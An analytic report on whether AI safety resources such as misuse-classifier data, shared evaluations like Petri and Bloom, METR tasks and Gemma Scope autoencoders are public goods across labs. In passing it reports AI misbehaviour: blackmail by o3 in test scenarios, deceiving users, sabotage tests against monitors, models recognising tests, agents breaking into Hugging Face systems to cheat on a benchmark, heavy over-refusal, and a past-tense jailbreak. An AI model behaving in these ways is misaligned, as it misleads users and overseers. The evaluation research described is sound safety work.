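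The training data of a misuse classifier is a borderline case. It technically passes the first test, since Astroware trained classifiers of two sizes on the same examples. But the labels reflect someone's judgement about what to forbid. Astroware's staff reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with public benchmarks, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them. For example, one benchmark labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, while Astroware considered it an obvious exaggeration. A lab that agreed with the benchmark would have to relabel the data before using it.

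The second and third tests give different answers for different parts of the data. Sharma and colleagues generated harmful questions, and then had a model without safety training answer them. A question about a chemical weapon contains little that would help anyone make one, but a correct answer might contain a lot, and could also teach another model the subject. They also had a model invent new ways of getting past safeguards, so that the classifier could learn to recognise them, and those examples amount to a collection of attacks. Even the questions could help an attacker, who could train a copy of the classifier on them and practise against it in private. (The same is true of any classifier that people can download, including Astroware's.)

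On the fourth test, one lab's use of the data doesn't interfere with another's. But classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share weaknesses, so an attack that works against one lab's classifier may work against all of them. The protection each lab gets from the data could therefore fall as more labs rely on it.

The best solution is probably to split up the data. The lab could publish the rules and the harmless examples, share the harmful questions with labs it trusts, and keep the harmful answers and invented attacks to itself. A recipient with its own models could generate replacements for the withheld data, at some cost.

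### Two rankings of what is safe to share

An informal 2024 ranking of areas for collaboration between companies lists risk assessments, third-party audits, incident reporting, staff background checks and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) as low-risk to share. It lists evaluations, cybersecurity and alignment techniques (methods that aim to make a model do what its developers intend) as higher-risk. Evaluations might alert a rival to a capability it could sell, security work involves sensitive information, and alignment techniques are hard to separate from improvements in performance.

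Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation between rival states, with the United States and China as their main example. They rate four areas of technical work on four risks: that cooperation advances AI capabilities in general, that it helps the rival in particular, that it exposes other sensitive information, and that it gives someone an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

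| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
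| Infrastructure (shared software and computing) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, but add that rivals should not necessarily avoid the latter two. No rating in the table is higher than moderate.

Both rankings are based on judgement, not measurement. They agree that general procedures are safer to share than evaluations. Their ratings of security differ because they are rating different things. The company ranking calls security higher-risk, while Bucknall and colleagues include standards for protecting model weights among the low-risk protocols. Bucknall and colleagues recommend sharing only the high-level standards and say that each developer must keep its own security measures confidential.

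The company ranking has the same ambiguity. Its text lists incident reporting as low-risk and cybersecurity as higher-risk, but its summary table reverses them. A shared form for reporting incidents is a protocol and reveals almost nothing, whereas a completed form may describe a weakness or a new capability of one lab's model. Security advice similarly ranges from general good practice to the layout of one company's defences.

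The two rankings also differ in scope. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate alignment techniques as an area, and some of the risks they rate would matter less between two American labs. A government may worry that a joint test for biological weapons will pass specialist knowledge to a foreign rival, while a company is more likely to worry about losing customers.

Evaluations are relatively risky in both rankings, but the category is very broad. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger that testing whether a model makes false or biased statements would expose sensitive information. They are more concerned about tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and about sharing techniques that draw out its best performance.

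## Are safety evaluations public goods across labs?

Any number of labs can use the same safety test design, but somebody has to pay to run the test on each new model. An evaluation is therefore closer to a public good if it costs more to design than to run, and if it stays useful for a long time after every lab has a copy.

### What a test costs to build and to run

An evaluation has seven main parts, which cost money at different times.

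| Part | What it is | When it costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of the harm to test for and how a model might cause it | Once, with occasional revisions |
| Tasks | The questions or scenarios | Once, until they need replacing |
| Scoring | The rules or grading model that turn transcripts into results | Once to design, plus checks on each new model |
| Running software | Programs that send tasks to a model and record what it does | Once, plus maintenance |
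| Human baselines | Measurements of how well or how fast people do the same tasks | Once per task |
| Elicitation | Finding the prompts and tools that draw out a model's best performance | For every model |
| Computing | Processor time or fees for the runs themselves | For every run |

Published cost figures are easiest to find for computing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe shared software for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They tried it on nine models and nine benchmarks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, but a full evaluation takes many runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight of these benchmarks. For newer models, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs of several hundred dollars for one pass through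 a popular set of software-repair tasks, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version that includes images.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped dramatically, while the cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen. The likely reason is that developers want to test their best models, which are larger and reason at greater length.

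Human baselines are a different kind of expense. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has 189 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), 140 skilled people made 563 attempts at them so that METR could estimate how long each task takes a person. The tasks METR has published take between one minute and seven and a half hours. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, and recorded people's screens to prevent cheating. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, so each usable result took about 1.6 attempts.

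For a rough cost split, we can assume that each of those 563 attempts cost $250 (two and a half hours at $100 an hour), or about $141,000 in total. Running a model once through all 189 tasks would cost about $350 at the average price that Kapoor and colleagues paid. METR's longer tasks probably cost more, but even at ten times the price, one run through them all would cost only $3,500.

If five labs each tested ten models, with one pass per model at the lower price, a lab working alone would pay about $144,500, nearly all of it for the baselines. If the five split the cost of the baselines, each would pay about $31,700, a saving of 78%. This estimate leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, which would raise the percentage saved, and the cost of elicitation, which would lower it.

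Meta's benchmark of 20 research tasks, by contrast, is expensive to run. Testing one model takes 4,800 processor-hours, which cost $14,400 at $3 an hour. Testing ten models would cost about as much as all of METR's baselines in the estimate above, and sharing the benchmark would save none of that. The savings from sharing therefore vary by evaluation, and are largest for tests that need a lot of human work to build and little computing to run.

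*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) gives a formula for when it pays to build an automated test instead of having people review every run. The automated test breaks even after

N* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − rC_r)

runs. Here C_c is the one-time cost of preparing the test, C_h is the cost of human review per run, and C_e is the cost of an automated run. A fraction r of the automated results still needs a human check, at C_r each. If preparation costs $20,000, human review costs $50, an automated run costs $5 and one result in ten needs a $50 check, the test breaks even after 500 runs. Five labs that split the preparation would each need only 100. A small lab that does 200 runs a year might never build the test for itself, but would gain from a share in one within months.

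Even with computing, one group can pay for the runs and others can use the results. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, and other researchers have since used them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), for example, draws on 58,197 records from the leaderboard to study how to choose a coding agent on a limited budget. Published logs mostly help outsiders, because a developer needs test results for its own model before release, when nobody else can have published any.

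### How Petri became a shared tool

Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, is a good candidate for sharing because it is mostly easy to adopt and hard to design. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. One of Anthropic's examples tells the auditor, an AI model, to pose as a hospital administrator and let the target model discover a memo about shutting down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The auditor then plays the user and invents the files and tools that the target sees. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, picks out quotations from the transcript and then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. Anthropic found that collecting quotations first made the judge less likely to make up details.

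Anthropic used the October 2025 release to test 14 models from several developers, with 111 seed instructions. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took turns as auditor and judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anthropic's ranking of its own model as joint safest could reflect bias. Using judges from three companies partly addressed this concern, although Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

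The trial also showed that a general tool doesn't work equally well on every model. Kimi K2 and one of OpenAI's open models often formatted tool calls incorrectly when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service, which made their results harder to interpret. Finding and fixing such problems for each model is part of the adaptation cost.

In the second version, in January 2026, Anthropic brought the number of seed instructions to 181 and tried to make the scenarios more realistic. It also asked outside researchers to contribute scenarios. If they do, Anthropic benefits from having published the tool.

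The third version of Petri followed in May 2026. It separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each independently, and it works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's free tools. At the same time, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, to keep it independent of any lab so that others would see its results as neutral. A lab that doubts a competitor's test has less reason to use it, so neutral ownership could make the tool more widely useful without changing the software.

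Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which could already connect to most developers' models. The British government thus paid for one layer of Petri, Anthropic added a second, and xAI later added a third.

Anthropic, xAI and the UK institute are known to use Petri, and the institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* can run audits inside the coding agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. This makes OpenAI's and Google's products easier to test, but it doesn't show that either company uses Petri. They might, since anyone can download it without saying so.

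### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Before Petri was public, Anthropic used an earlier version of its auditor in an exchange with OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each accessed the other's models through the same paid API that outside programmers use, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other's tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

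*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. They ran the auditor on 250 scenarios, put models in hand-built situations that tempt them to misbehave, and tested whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitoring model noticing. They judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for drug and bomb recipes, often when the simulated user simply asked. In one hand-built scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

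OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models kept to their instructions very well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, less well. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, as though asking about history, was an especially effective jailbreak. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and got more answers right, but also made more things up. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios designed to provoke lying or sabotage, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

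It is less clear how much either lab discovered that its own tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched problems it was already working on. Some of the subject matter was new to it, such as whistleblowing and the odd spiritual language that models can drift into during very long conversations. Bowman and colleagues described Anthropic's gain in general terms, as new evidence about robustness and instruction-following and many ideas for better tests. This is fairly modest evidence that a rival's tests reveal unknown dangers. Confirmation still has some value, because a lab can't be sure that it has evaluated its own models correctly.

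The exchange revealed more about the tests themselves. OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on one jailbreak test. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from grading mistakes. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked a model down for politely steering the user towards something harmless. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

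Anthropic's auditor had a similar weakness. Its software passed information about tools as plain text, a method Anthropic had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's own tool system. Almost certainly for that reason, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, a flagship model, because its software didn't support the necessary interface. OpenAI had developed many of its scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own models, and Claude's weaknesses may be different.

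A test that looks general may contain assumptions about the models its makers know best. It is less useful to other labs until someone finds and removes those assumptions. Running the test on a competitor's model is a good way to find them, and removing them helps everyone who uses the test. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but thought more standardized software would make the next round easier.

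Anthropic expects joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in another company's models. It considers publishing test materials more scalable. Six weeks after the joint results came out, it released Petri and said that anyone could use it to approximately recreate Anthropic's findings. Any developer could then repeat much of the two companies' private exchange on its own models.

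### A second agreement, apparently abandoned

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a more formal arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, look for safety problems, and keep none of the data. Mint reported the same terms. Both articles described the negotiations as ongoing and relied on a report in The Information.

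The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, has a different emphasis. Its headline is in the past tense, and its summary describes the idea as one from the recent past. Two days after Rai, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had got as far as drawing up contracts and had then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan took this account from a podcast, but it fits the headline better than Rai's does. By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have announced a signed agreement.

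Ehsan suggests several reasons why a lab might back out. A rival that tests a model learns where the model fails and collects answers it could use to train a cheaper imitation. If the rival reports a danger in writing and the lab releases the model anyway, the report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the agreement covered models already on sale, and a rival could learn a lot about those as a customer. The promise to keep no data was presumably meant to address the second. The third is more serious, but it applies to any outside tester who puts a warning in writing. Both companies have since agreed to let outsiders look much more closely. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give four independent evaluators access to unreleased models, source code and training data. Tom's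 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. If legal risk were the main obstacle, the companies would have been reluctant to make these arrangements too, although political pressure may have left them little choice.

An independent evaluator can also apply methods from one lab at another without revealing either lab's secrets to the other. METR is one of OpenAI's four evaluators and has also investigated incidents at Anthropic, so what it learns about testing at one company can improve its work at the other. But the companies still control what outsiders see, and their plans for an industry standards body could change who does this work.

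### How tests wear out

Petri's software works just as well when more labs use it, but its scenarios might not. Wide use can make a test less useful for all labs in three ways: its contents can get into training data (contamination), developers can train their models to do well on it, and models can learn to recognise it.

In a test of ability, contamination lets a model score well from memory, as two competitors' models may have done in the machine-learning competitions that Meta used. A model can also look for the answers during the test, which keeping the test out of the training data does not prevent. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

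Tests of behaviour have no answer key to memorise, but contamination could still make their results misleading. A model trained on a scenario and the behaviour its makers wanted might behave well in that scenario and badly in a slightly different one. Anthropic recommended new and varied test data for this reason in advice published in November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

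Training towards a test is harder to detect, because outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on or why. A lab can do it without cheating. If it makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a public test, it has selected for that test, even if none of them was trained on it. The score may then improve without any improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure.

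OpenAI's accuracy tests show how that could happen. The Claude models made up very few facts about real people, largely because they declined to answer so many questions. This isn't evidence that Anthropic trained towards the test, but a developer could report a low rate of false statements by making its model refuse more often, and users might find the result less helpful. Kumari gives a similar example from Anthropic's advice. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, yet it may fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help.

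The best measurements concern test recognition. Some models state in their reasoning that they think they are in a test, and a model that behaves well for this reason may behave worse with real users. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios with more concrete detail and added a filter that makes the auditor redo any message that seems implausible. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone reduced explicit statements of suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the filter alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures do not cover any suspicion the models did not state.

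A drawback of the remedies is that a more realistic test can produce a better score simply because models find fewer temptations to act on. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. Anthropic's staff looked at the transcripts and concluded that the temptations had most likely become so well hidden that the models missed them.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. This raised the "realism win rate", their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. If the name is accurate, 50% would mean that nobody could tell the two apart. The extra realism did not significantly change how often models cheated on their coding tasks, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic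 audits, at least for that kind of misbehaviour.

Recognition is only partly a result of sharing. A model can detect that a scenario is artificial even if nobody has used it before, so private tests have this problem too. Sharing makes it worse when published scenarios and transcripts get into training data and later models learn from them what a typical test looks like. Contamination is more clearly a result of publication, because a test kept inside one lab is unlikely to be in another lab's training data.

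Trying to keep models from recognizing tests also makes the tests harder to share. The most realistic audit of a model uses the system prompt, tools and code that surround it in actual use, and for many products only the developer has all of these. Petri Dish works with coding agents that outsiders can run. For an assistant that a lab uses only internally, the lab can download the shared auditor but has to supply the system prompt, tools and code itself. As models get better at spotting tests, more of the work may therefore become specific to one lab.

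### What it costs to keep tests useful

The simplest protection is to keep some of the tasks secret. METR has published 11 of its 78 task families (groups of similar tasks) and kept the rest private. Other researchers can examine the published tasks to check how METR works, while the private ones remain useful for testing new models. But outsiders can't check the private tasks for mistakes or run them on models that METR hasn't tested. The published families are therefore a public good, while the private ones are at best a club good that METR can offer to selected labs.

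Another approach is to generate new scenarios for every test. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. An AI model works out what the behaviour would look like, then invents scenarios that might provoke it. A later stage acts out the scenarios with the target model, and a judge scores the results. The team took only a few days to plan, refine and generate tests of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models. Because the scenarios differ between runs, a developer can't simply train on a fixed list.

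Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in two ways. They gave a model secret instructions to behave oddly and compared it with the same model without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine out of ten oddities. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86.

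Unlike fixed tests, generated tests have the weakness that their results depend on which model runs them. When Claude Opus 4.1 ran the scenarios for one of the oddities, an excessively cheerful manner, the scores of the two versions differed by about 6 points out of 10. When GPT-5 ran them, the scores differed by only 1 point. Two labs that both use Bloom can therefore get different results for the same model unless they agree on the settings. Bloom's scenarios are new each time, but the method for producing them is public, so a developer could generate thousands of practice scenarios and train on those.

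Whichever protection a lab chooses, somebody eventually has to replace old material. Petri went through three versions in about seven months, so what looked like a one-time cost in October 2025 now recurs, which changes the economics of sharing.

Upkeep increases the amount that labs could save by sharing a test. Suppose that a test costs 60 to build and another 20 a year to update. Over five years, with updates in the last four, a lab working alone would pay 140, while each of five labs sharing the cost would pay 28. But donating the software once isn't enough, because someone has to keep paying for updates. A lab may be willing to give away a tool it has already built but not to maintain it for its rivals. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now maintains Petri, but the work still costs money.

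Second, sharing can shorten a test's useful life. Suppose a set of tasks costs 60 and stays useful for four years if one lab keeps it private, so that lab pays an average of 15 a year. If publication cuts the useful life to one year, five labs that split the cost of a new set every year pay 12 each, only 3 a year less than with private sets. Three labs would pay 20 each, so private sets would cost them less. Splitting the cost of published tasks saves money only if the number of labs is greater than the ratio of a private set's useful life to a published set's.

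A club could do better than either arrangement. If the five labs shared the tasks with each other and managed to keep them out of their training data, the tasks might still last four years, and each lab would pay only 3 a year. But each lab would have to trust the other four not to train on the tasks, and outsiders would have to trust all five.

Wear affects some parts of a test much more than others, so labs can publish the software that runs it, the threat model and most of the scoring method with little loss, and keep part of the task set private. Human baselines are harder to handle because they apply only to particular tasks. If METR replaced a third of its tasks, new baselines for them would cost about $47,000 at the price assumed earlier. Bloom can write new scenarios in a few days, but it can't measure how long they would take a person, so tests that compare models with people will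 remain expensive to renew.

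## Are interpretability tools public goods across labs?

Interpretability tools mostly keep their value when many labs use them, unlike safety tests, which can lose theirs. But some of the most expensive tools work on only one model. Google DeepMind has released thousands of small networks, called sparse autoencoders, that help researchers see what happens inside its Gemma models. Anyone can use them to study Gemma, but they don't work on Anthropic's Claude.

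Secrecy seems to be a smaller obstacle. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) consider interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish". It was the subject of 24% of the company safety papers they counted.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list at every layer. For several years, most researchers thought that a model had more concepts to keep track of than numbers to store them in. According to this theory, called superposition, the model represents each concept as a combination of many numbers, and the combinations overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google DeepMind uses:

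1. Researchers run the model on billions of words of text and record its activations at one point, such as the end of layer 12. Each recording is a list x of n numbers.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). In Gemma Scope, this list has between about 16,000 and about a million entries. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few stay active.
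3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the long list: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction, meaning one particular combination of the n numbers, and f gives the amount of each direction to add.
4. Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in f). The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using too many directions. A larger λ gives simpler but less accurate descriptions.

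Somebody then has to work out what each direction means. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, automate this step. They show an AI model some passages that activate a direction and some that don't, and ask it for an explanation. They then test whether a model can use the explanation to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled list. One direction in Gemma 3 seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

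Any lab can copy these formulas, but the trained matrices work only at one place in one model. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 outputs 2,304 numbers from each layer and the 9-billion-parameter version outputs 3,584, so an encoder trained on one can't process the other's activations. Even if two models output the same number of values, they would use them differently, because each starts training from its own random values.

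### What Gemma Scope cost

Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google publishes. They needed so many because each layer of a model requires its own. They trained autoencoders of two sizes at three points in every layer of two models, the smaller with 26 layers and the larger with 42, for a total of 408. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, they released over 2,000.

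Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, excluding the computing used by a larger model that helped train it. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations because storage was much cheaper than running Gemma again for every new autoencoder. The activations from a single point in the larger model would fill more than 100 one-terabyte drives.

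If ten university groups had each trained a full set of autoencoders, they would have needed about twice the computing used to train GPT-3. Few would have tried, since researchers studying modern models had normally trained autoencoders for only a single layer. Gemma Scope therefore made new research possible more than it saved computing on research that would have happened anyway. Google DeepMind's announcement of a second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists outside studies that used the first release to investigate hallucinations, uncover secret knowledge in a model, and train safer models.

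A rival with its own model saves none of this computing, because training autoencoders is a set-up cost that recurs with each model. If a lab spent $100 million on training a model and a full set of autoencoders cost 15% of that, as it did for Gemma, the lab would pay $15 million whether or not Google had published anything. It could spend much less by covering only a few layers.

Google needed new autoencoders when it moved to Gemma 3, so McDougall and colleagues trained them for all five sizes of the model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and training over a trillion parameters. The team adapted its old training code and kept the same learning rate and batch size, so the method carried over. In May 2026, Decode Research, a group that builds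 interpretability software, published a set of autoencoders for Gemma 4 on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse and test such tools.

Closely related models need less new work. Lieberum and colleagues tested autoencoders from a base model, which has had only pre-training, on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. The predictions worsened only slightly more than with autoencoders trained on the chat model itself, although the base autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. For Gemma 3, the team saved time by making each chat autoencoder from an adjusted copy of the base one.

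Gemma Scope, Google's set of autoencoders for its Gemma models, is close to a pure public good among people who study or build on Gemma. A company that fine-tunes Gemma for its own product can probably use the autoencoders with little or no further training. Researchers can also use them to study fine-tuning, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on the second release.

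Google also benefited from methods published by Anthropic and OpenAI, though it paid for its own autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues used two Anthropic designs for tools that span several layers, and an Anthropic measure of how much each part of a model influences an answer. Without a shortcut, the computing for such tools grows with the square of the number of layers. The team avoided most of that growth by using a variant of code by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI.

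None of these figures measures how useful autoencoders are. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper in which a Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, describes a wider disappointment: different teams that mapped the same model got different results, features were vaguer than their labels, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection.

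After the disappointing results, McDougall and colleagues were less excited to see others design new autoencoders and more interested in seeing others use autoencoders to debug strange behaviour. The results also have some public value, since a lab that reads them can avoid spending millions on a full set of autoencoders for its own model.

### Software that works on many models

General software transfers much better than autoencoders do. Four widely known examples are TransformerLens, NNsight, Anthropic's circuit tracer and Neuronpedia.

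| Software | What it does | Where it works | Who makes it or contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Records a model's activations and lets researchers change them | A list of supported open-weight language models | Independent researchers; Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, started it |
| NNsight | Does the same, either locally or on remote servers | Most models written in PyTorch, a standard programming library | NDIF, a US academic project |
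| Circuit tracer | Traces the internal steps that lead to an answer | Open-weight models that already have transcoders | Anthropic, Decode Research and outside researchers |
| Neuronpedia | Displays autoencoders, labels and circuits in a browser | Models for which somebody has supplied them | Companies, universities and individuals |

The circuit tracer is free, general software, but it works on a model only after someone has trained transcoders for that model. Transcoders are related to autoencoders and learn to imitate what part of a layer does to its input. McDougall and colleagues trained the most elaborate type, which spans all of a model's layers, for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, presumably because of the cost.

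Neuronpedia hosts contributions from Alibaba, OpenAI, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Fudan University. Many of its autoencoders come from individual researchers. For example, Andy Arditi supplied a set for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and David Chanin supplied sets for several model families. The site has separate sets for three generations of Alibaba's models, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, so this work also starts again with each new model.

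Competing labs have also worked together on methods. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and the nonprofit EleutherAI jointly repeated and extended Anthropic's research on circuit tracing. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced new collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore contribute to the shared software and may also use it.

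Good figures on use are hard to find. The Hugging Face landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* has no download count because the autoencoders are in separate repositories. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of labs' use, because one download by a lab that then applies the software to every new model could matter more than a thousand by students. Published studies are better evidence, but they mostly record use by people who publish, and a lab that uses NNsight on an unreleased model does not have to report it.

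### Outsiders can't look inside closed models

Most interpretability tools need a model's weights or activations. Outsiders can get those for Gemma, Qwen or gpt-oss, but not for Claude or the leading GPT and Gemini models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used an API, so neither could have run a circuit tracer on the other's models. Petri needs only a model's answers, so anyone with API access to the model can test it with Petri.

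This limits outsiders much more than it limits labs. OpenAI has full access to its own models and can use Anthropic's published software on them without Anthropic's permission or knowledge. In that sense, the software is a public good among labs. But the lab that owns the model keeps the results unless it decides to publish them. Lieberum and colleagues noted that some of the most ambitious earlier work on autoencoders used proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on.

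A lab could let outsiders study a closed model without releasing the weights. NNsight already lets researchers send experiments to remote servers that host large open-weight models, and a lab could run a similar service for its closed models. It would have reason to hesitate, since detailed access to activations could help attackers get around safeguards or help rivals imitate the model.

The access limit matters more as the text models produce reveals less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If tests that use only a model's text miss more problems, labs will need to examine its activations more often, which outsiders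 won't be able to do.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. A lab probably captures more of the benefit from this work, because it helps the lab fix its own products. Other labs can still learn from the methods if Anthropic publishes them, but a monitor built for Claude won't work on GPT.

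### Do findings carry over to the strongest models?

Outsiders study open-weight models partly because they hope closed models work similarly. Only a closed model's developer can check this directly. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from researchers trying to reproduce, on small open models, what a lab found in its own model.

Some of these attempts have succeeded. Anthropic had found that transcoders spanning several layers explain an answer in fewer steps than single-layer transcoders do. McDougall and colleagues got generally the same result on Gemma 3, including its 1-billion-parameter version.

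In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that Anthropic's researchers had used, in which a model must identify a city's state before naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. These results suggest that different models have enough in common for the same methods to work, but they don't show that, for example, models deceive users in the same way.

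Scaling up from very simple models has worked less well. According to Astral Codex Ten, strategies that worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models. Today's open-weight models are far more realistic than those networks, and some have a trillion parameters, so size alone may no longer be the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that a dangerous behaviour might appear only in the most capable models. For example, if open models are worse at solving hard problems without writing down their reasoning, researchers can't fully study that ability in them, however good their tools are.

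### Do labs need autoencoders at all?

Recent work on neurons could change the economics of interpretability. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Neurons are already part of every model, so researchers don't have to train anything to get them. Most researchers had given up on interpreting them one at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

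The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this neuron detects V shapes, which both kinds of picture contain. He concluded that researchers had mistaken related meanings for arbitrary mixtures. In one of the essay's examples from language models, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

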